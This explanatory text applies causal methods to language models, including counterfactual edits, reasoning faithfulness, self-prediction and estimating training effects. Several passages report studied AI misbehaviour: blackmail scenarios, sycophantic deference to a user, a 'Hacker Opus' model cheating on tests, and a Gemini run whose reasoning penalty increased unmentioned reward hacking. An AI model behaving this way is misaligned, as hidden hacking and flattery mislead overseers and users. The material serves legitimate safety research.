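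Human editors provide a reference standard. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them as if one aspect of the meal (the food, service, noise or ambiance) had been different. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five other people then labelled each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

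Researchers can measure an effect as the difference in a classifier's output between two such reviews, then score any method meant to estimate that effect against the measurement. Most of the methods tested did worse than a simple baseline that searches for a different real review with the desired combination of aspects.

Human edits still only approximate what the diner would have written. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead generates texts from an SCM. The equations set an applicant's attributes, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement from them, using a fixed persona and template as background factors. For a counterfactual, the three-step evaluation determines the new attributes, and GPT-4o writes the statement again.

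Model-written edits had beaten matching methods on CEBaB, but they did much worse on these datasets. They scored 0.49 for ranking the effects of different changes correctly, compared with 0.74 for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues suggest that models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating how people edit short reviews.

The distinction between editing a loan form and earning more applies here too. In the CV dataset, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can also change those. A test of a model's claim that gender played no part in its reading of a particular CV should edit the gender but leave education and work experience unchanged.

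### Editing the written reasoning

Researchers can also intervene on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In early tests on Claude models, they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after they corrupt a key step, it may not have depended on that step.

If a handwritten edit to a step doesn't change the model's answer, that is poor evidence that the step was irrelevant, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of changing sentences in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, or copied from another model or another context, had almost no effect. Replacements resampled from the model itself had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or the reporting entirely.

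Resampling also gave more convincing evidence that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on what the model did. A reader who took those sentences as the motive for blackmail would probably have been wrong.

### What a failed prediction shows

Suppose a model's explanation doesn't mention a hint, but removing the hint changes the answer. The model may have had information about the hint's effect and left it out, or it may have had no such information. The edit may also have changed the answer by altering something besides the hint. These problems have different remedies, and a few extra runs can help tell them apart.

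| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Chance | Run the original and edited prompts again several times |
| A bad edit | Make the same change in different words, and try a placebo edit |
| A predictor's mistake | Ask several predictors who have seen the same explanation |
| A poor self-model | Ask the model whether removing the hint would change its answer, and see whether it gets this wrong too |
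| An unfaithful account | Ask the same question, and see whether it gets this right despite having left out the hint |

Asking a model directly whether a hint changed its answer draws attention to the hint, so the test should also include hints that made no difference. Otherwise a model that always answers "yes" would appear to report accurately what changed its answers.

Some evidence supports both of the last two causes. Hase and Potts found that describing the test to a chat model made its reasoning noticeably more informative, which suggests that the model could already identify some decisive cues. In the house-price study, ignorance is more likely. For one model, 91.4% of the failed edits on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt, so an unstable decision boundary can't explain most of them. Mayne and colleagues also report that models can calculate the distances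 involved, so poor self-prediction is the most likely remaining explanation.

In the study of 18 models, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations of income predictions more likely, but changes in race and sex didn't. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to describe complicated judgements, not that they conceal bias. But those models had no obvious reason to hide anything, so the finding may not apply to a model that has one.

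### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Hase and Potts trained models on reasoning that helps a second model predict their answers. After training, the second model caught 87% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer to a logic problem, up from 12%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. In one example, gpt-oss-120b still deferred to the user after training, but its reasoning now showed that it was doing so. It first argued that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

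The improvement was much smaller, about 2 points, on ordinary variations of a question. On two of the four datasets, predictions made without the reasoning improved as well, so even that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training also did little for cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used more varied material. Its program, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs 5 to 15 prompt edits to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers then trained two Qwen models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved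 substantially on new cases, including prompts from a different source and planted hints, which the training had not targeted.

That doesn't show that the models learned to look inward, because Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects about as well as they did from the conversation alone. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This is compatible with the 18-model study, where models had a small advantage when explaining themselves, because the outside models in that study had not been trained on the model they were explaining. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers evidence that models do learn to look inward. After similar training, a model's behaviour drifted, and its predictions matched the new behaviour better than they matched the answers it had been trained to give.

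Teaching models to write full explanations has worked less well than teaching them to answer yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Giving a predictor tools that read the model's activations didn't improve its predictions.

For any of these prompts, running the edit is more reliable than asking the model about it. Self-prediction would be more valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when researchers want to know whether a model's unstated suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. If a model predicts correctly on prompts that researchers can edit, that is some reason to trust its answers on cases they can't, but nobody has yet measured how much.

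## Effects of training choices when the run cannot be repeated

Someone might claim that a model would have scored four points lower on an algebra test if it had been trained without a certain archive of forum posts. The unit of analysis for this claim is a whole training run. The largest models often have only one, and repeating it without the archive could take months.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat a training choice like a medical treatment. They define the effect of a change a to a training recipe ψ on an outcome y as

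τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where y(a) is the outcome with the change and y(∅) is the outcome without it. The recipe includes everything the developer controls, such as the architecture, the data and the random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. E averages over whatever the developer can't control.

Fixing the seeds gives the effect of a training choice on one particular run, which an investigator needs to explain why that model behaves as it does. A developer choosing data for the next model needs the average effect for runs of that kind, estimated over many seeds.

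### What an estimate needs

Estimating the effect of a training choice without a second run requires a well-defined alternative, comparable cases with and without the treatment, no spillover between them, and some variation in the treatment, each of which is hard to achieve in training.

"Without the archive" could describe several different runs. If the archive makes up 5% of the training text, the run without it could be 5% shorter, repeat other documents, or use new documents to fill the gaps. The shorter run might score lower because it had less training. A testable version would be "the same seed and number of steps, with each archive document replaced by one drawn at random from the rest of the data". Researchers should also specify what happens to copies of the posts on other websites.

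Published models trained with and without forum data aren't comparable, because they differ in many other ways. For example, König and colleagues note that newer models need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmarks, so release date confounds a comparison of older and newer architectures.

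Spillover is hard to avoid because every document updates the same weights, so training on one document can change how well the model predicts all the others. By contrast, giving a drug to one patient usually doesn't affect other patients.

Many training choices don't vary within a run. If a run uses only one architecture, its logs can't show how another would have performed, just as the logs of a router that always turns reasoning on can't show how the model would have performed with reasoning off. Exposure to documents does vary, since some are in the training data and others aren't, and the model sees some earlier than others. Most methods for single runs depend on this variation.

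### Chance differences between runs

Even two complete runs, one with the archive and one without, may not be enough to measure its effect. Suppose scores on the algebra test have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. The difference between the two runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. With eight independent runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to 1 point, and a gap of 4 points would be convincing.

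Using the same seed for both runs removes differences in starting weights and data order. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this for a very small change to the data. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each, in four conditions with eight seeds per condition. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the training batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage, which described a real person, described an invented person, or consisted of random characters. The fourth condition kept the original row. Models with the same seed had identical weights until that step.

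Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two prose passages predicted it better than their twins that had seen the other. The advantage was 0.044 nats for the real person and 0.039 for the invented one. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and an advantage of 0.04 nats corresponds to a token probability about 4% higher. The advantage appeared with all eight seeds.

By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect an effect for either passage. For the passage about the invented person, this is good evidence of forgetting, because the experiment could reliably detect an effect of 0.025 nats and the original effect was 0.039. For the passage about the real person, the smallest reliably detectable effect was 0.079 nats, so the experiment could easily have missed the original effect of 0.044 even if none of it had faded.

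The size of the effect also depends on the outcome measure. By the end of training, the altered row had moved the weights 44% as far as a change of seed would have, but it had no detectable effect on the model's loss (its average prediction error) on other text. Someone who measured only the change in weights might conclude that a single row mattered a great deal.

### Smaller models and substitute treatments

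The most common substitute for retraining a large model is to train small models with and without the archive in their training data, using several seeds, and extrapolate to the large model's size. Suppose the archive adds 1 point for models with 100 million parameters, 2 points at 1 billion and 3 points at 10 billion. If the effect keeps growing by 1 point with every tenfold increase in size, it is 4 points at 100 billion.

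Extrapolation magnifies noise. If each of the three estimates has a standard error of 1 point, the estimate for the large model has a standard error of about 1.5 points, even if the straight line is right. The line may also be wrong. If the effect levels off at 3 points, more small runs in this range will not reveal it.

König and colleagues cite successful predictions, including one by Bi and colleagues, who predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. But several studies that König and colleagues cite found that scaling laws, the formulas behind such predictions, hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Removing a dataset changes that mix, so a claim about its removal needs separate evidence that the effect carries over to larger models. Small models also can't show how a dataset affects abilities that appear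 only in large ones. If every small model scores no better than chance on the algebra test, the archive will seem to have no effect.

As another substitute for retraining a large model without a set of documents, researchers often train the finished model further on those documents. According to König and colleagues, this tends to overestimate how much private text a model would reveal. The extra training usually repeats each document several times, whereas the original training may have included it only once, early enough for the model to forget it.

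Developers can sometimes repeat a later stage of training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic. They suspected that training on badly designed tasks, which models can pass by cheating, might damage a model's behaviour more generally. To test this, they trained a version of Claude, called "Hacker Opus", on the worst such tasks they could find.

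Hacker Opus cheated on many tests, but it was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It still refused harmful requests, such as helping with a terrorist plot, unless the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. This is evidence against the claim that a few bad tasks make a model harmful in every setting, since even training on a high concentration of them didn't. Finding out how much the bad tasks in an ordinary training run contribute to cheating would still require a run without them.

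### Branching from a checkpoint

Developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training. *Rewriting History* (2025) uses them to rerun only part of a run. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint from just before the data of interest.
2. Edit the relevant documents in the next stretch of training data, for example so that two terms no longer appear together.
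3. Train from the checkpoint on the edited data.
4. Compare the result with the checkpoint that the original data produced.

The versions with and without the edit share everything up to the branch, and rerunning the last 5% of training takes about 5% as much compute as a full run. As with reruns of a frozen model, a second branch without the edit shows how much the result varies regardless of the edit.

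A branch measures only the effect of data used after the checkpoint. If the forum posts are spread evenly through training, a branch at 95% starts from a model already trained on 95% of them, so a small effect in that branch wouldn't show that the archive was unimportant. The time of measurement also matters, because an effect found soon after the edit may fade if training continues, as the prose passages in Speck and Shepard's experiment suggest.

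### Inserting documents at random

A developer can plan an experiment within a training run that cannot be repeated. Suppose a team writes 2,000 invented facts and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the model recalls 30% of the included facts and 2% of the others. Because randomisation makes the two groups comparable, the team can estimate that including a fact raises the recall rate by 28 percentage points.

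*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) extends this idea to many different experiments in a single training run. That run reproduced the results of five earlier studies, on subjects such as memorisation, data poisoning and forgetting. That is evidence that these experiments didn't affect one another much, but other combinations might.

Spillover could still bias the result. If the model learned a style from the inserted facts that helped it guess the omitted ones, recall of the omitted facts might have risen from 0% to 2%. The comparison would then show an effect of 28 points, although inserting the facts raised their own recall by 30. A third group of facts in a different style could help detect this.

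The method also needs an outcome for each document. A run produces 2,000 measurements of whether the model recalls a fact, but only one algebra score. Inserting a random half of the forum posts could therefore show how well the model recalls them, but not how they affected its algebra score.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what removing a training example would do without any retraining. As Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) explain in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, the usual approximation for the new weights is

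θ₋ₓ ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, x).

Here θ is the current weights, N is the number of training examples, and ∇L is the slope of the loss on example x. H describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change.

Suppose a model has one weight, and training sets it to the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is 3. The loss on each number is half its squared distance from the weight, so the slope for 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 would change the weight to 3 − 3/4 = 2.25. The weight would actually become the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. With 1,000 examples, the formula would underestimate the change by 0.1%.

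The formula works well here because the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it. Lesci and colleagues point out that language models typically don't meet these conditions, which can badly bias the estimates.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses a newer method that follows the actual steps of training. With the starting parameters and data order fixed, the model's output depends only on how much weight each training example gets. If training is smooth enough, the method calculates exactly how the output responds to small changes in those weights. To check these calculations, the researchers resume training from a saved state with the same data order.

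Even an exact score for a small change may not predict the effect of removing an entire archive, because the effect may not grow in proportion to the change. The score also applies only to that run and to the part of training the method covered. Another seed could give a different ranking. Such scores are therefore more useful to an investigator studying one model than to a developer choosing data for the next one.

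### Testing attribution scores by retraining

A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's output from which examples that model was trained on. Researchers fit the formula by training many models on different subsets of the data, so the method is mostly practical for small models.

Researchers commonly test both kinds of method with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes:

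1. Draw random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict the model's output.
3. Train a model on each subset and record its actual output.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the outputs.

For example, if a method ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means the rankings match exactly.

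Because the LDS compares only rankings, multiplying every prediction by ten wouldn't change it. A high LDS therefore doesn't support the claim that the archive is worth four points. The LDS also uses random subsets of the training data, while the archive is a group of similar documents, and removing similar documents together may have a different effect. A better test is to train small models with and without similar archives and compare the predicted and actual changes in points.

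The retraining also has to match the claim. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) tests a prediction about the average run by retraining several times on each subset and averaging the results, while *MathaMAGICal* tests a prediction about one particular run by repeating its exact data order.

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards. It generates its own training data, so removing some of that data changes what it generates later. *RL-IF* (2026) tested attribution on simulated robots by removing 100 different sets of 4,096 samples. For each set, the researchers retrained the model 32 times and let it generate new data during training. Those 3,200 training runs would be too expensive for anyone to repeat with a large language model.

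### Datasets that can replace each other

Adding up separate scores for each dataset fails when datasets can substitute for one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The model gains an ability if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2, and at least one of groups 3 and 4.

Removing any single group changes nothing, because another can replace it, but removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the ability. A method that divides the credit equally would give each group a score of 0.25. It would then predict a result of 0.5 both for training on groups 1 and 2, which actually gives none of the ability, and for training on groups 1 and 3, which gives all of it.

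The claim "without this dataset, the model would not do this" is therefore false for each of the four groups, even though the ability comes entirely from the four together. If other websites contain much the same algebra help as the forum archive, removing the archive may have no effect. An investigator who wants to remove an ability should test removing similar datasets together.

### Comparing trends within one run

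Researchers can sometimes find a natural experiment in a run that has already finished. Lesci and colleagues do this with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure memorisation, which they define as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict that text.

Suppose researchers have checkpoints of a model from before and after it trained on some text. They measure each checkpoint's average log-likelihood on that text and on similar text the model never saw. Values closer to zero mean better predictions.

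| Text | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | −3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Unseen | −3.1 | −2.8 | +0.3 |

The seen text improved by 1.0 nats, but some of that improvement came from training on everything else. The unseen text improved by 0.3 nats. If the seen text would have improved by the same amount had the model not trained on it, it would have reached −2.7, so the estimated effect of training on it is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 nats. This means the model assigns the text about twice the probability it would have had without that training.

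Comparing only the final values would give −2.0 − (−2.8) = 0.8. That overstates the effect because the seen text was already 0.1 easier to predict before the model trained on it.

The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that the model would have improved equally on seen and unseen text if it had trained on neither. If the model improved by 1.0 on the seen text but would have improved by 0.5 anyway, the effect of training on that text is only 0.5. Researchers can check whether performance on the two kinds of text moved in parallel across earlier checkpoints, although that doesn't prove it would have continued to. The method also assumes that the model had not learned from the seen text before this training, which would be false if it had already seen a copy.

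Training on the seen text can also improve the model's performance on the unseen text, and this spillover can make the estimate too low. Suppose performance improved by 1.0 on the seen text and 0.3 on the unseen text, which gives an estimated effect of 0.7. If spillover caused 0.1 of the improvement on the unseen text, the general improvement was only 0.2, and the true effect is 0.8.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and training data. They sampled about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 unseen ones, and measured the models' predictions at 96 checkpoints, 1,000 training steps apart. The immediate effect of training on a text was stronger early in training, when the learning rate was higher and each step changed the weights more. Much of this early effect then faded, and by the end of the first pass through the data, the effect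 was strongest for the most recent text.

Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model was predictable from the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model. These results are averages for groups of texts, so they don't show how well a model memorised any single text. The method also can't measure how training on the texts affected the model's other abilities.

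### Comparing items on either side of a cutoff

Another natural experiment uses an arbitrary threshold. A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens before a language model reads it. A common type builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new entry, and stops at a size chosen in advance. The model reads "hello" as one token if it is in the vocabulary, and otherwise might read it as "he" and "llo".

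*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the probability of a word would change if it weren't in the vocabulary. Words in the vocabulary are generally more common than those outside it, so comparing all the words in each group would be misleading. But the last few entries to get in should be very similar to the first few that didn't, so the paper compares those instead, a method called regression discontinuity.

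The researchers continued building the vocabulary past its stopping point of 32,000 entries to see which entries would have come next. They then fitted a line with a jump at the cutoff to a window of 5,000 entries around it. For a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 just outside. This jump of 2.88 nats means that being in the vocabulary made a word more than 17 times as probable. For a model with 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

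This method assumes that the average log-probability would change smoothly across the cutoff if inclusion in the vocabulary had no effect. That is plausible because the vocabulary size was chosen in advance, and nothing else should change suddenly at entry 32,000. The estimates were unstable when the window contained fewer than 500 entries but stable when it contained at least 1,000 on each side of the cutoff.

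The result applies to entries near the cutoff. It doesn't predict the effect of doubling the vocabulary, because that would change how a large part of the training data is split into tokens. Lesci and colleagues also had to train their own models, since developers of open models don't usually publish the entries that just missed the cutoff.

Developers could use the same design for other thresholds if they kept the necessary records. For example, a developer who discards web pages below a certain quality score could save some that narrowly failed. The developer could then compare the model's predictions on these pages with its predictions on pages that narrowly passed, which would show the effect of training on such pages.

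### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Reports of training accidents often include a claim about what caused a change in a model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Such a penalty could teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

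Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google compared the model's behaviour at the start and end of training. Signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without properly doing the task, rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

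These figures describe one model before and after training, so they can't separate the penalty's effect from the effects of everything else the model learned. For example, a model that practises the same shortcut many times may stop discussing it because it no longer needs to work the shortcut out.

Google also looked at a comparable run without "thought visibility", which presumably means that the penalty could not apply to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Comparing the two runs is an informal difference-in-differences. If they would otherwise have followed parallel trends, the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

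The increase in silent hacks is harder to attribute. Suppose the penalised run starts with 100 hacks, of which the model mentions 89, and ends with 26% more, or 126, of which it mentions about 80. If the number of hacks also rose by 26% in the comparison run while the number mentioned stayed at 89, the silent share there would have risen to about 29% without any penalty on the reasoning. The penalty would then account for only about 7 points of the 25-percentage-point increase. If the amount of hacking in the comparison run didn't change, the penalty could account for nearly all of the increase.

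Attributing the 25-point increase to the penalty therefore requires knowing the silent share at the start and end of both runs. It also requires that the runs had no other relevant differences. One possible difference is the KL penalty, a common part of reinforcement learning that discourages a model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that adding one led models to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. If only one of Google's runs used a KL penalty, or if it was much stronger in one, that could explain some of the difference.

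If a program counts a hack as silent whenever the answer lacks words such as "cheat", a model that switches to vaguer language will appear to have stopped disclosing its hacks. To catch this error, people who don't know which run each answer came from could check a sample.

The unit of analysis is the training run, and this comparison has only one on each side. Thousands of answers from each run are enough to measure its silent share precisely, but not to estimate how much that share varies between seeds.

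I think the evidence is good enough to justify caution about penalising written reasoning, especially because the observed change fits the expected cause so well. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. That policy makes sense as long as the direction of the effect is right. The evidence is much weaker on the size of the effect and on what the same accident would do to a production model.

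Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

Google's run was small, so it may be one of the few training accidents that a developer can afford to repeat. Google could start from the same checkpoint and train on the same tasks with and without the penalty on the reasoning, using several seeds for each. Comparing the results would show how much of the increase in silent hacks the penalty caused.
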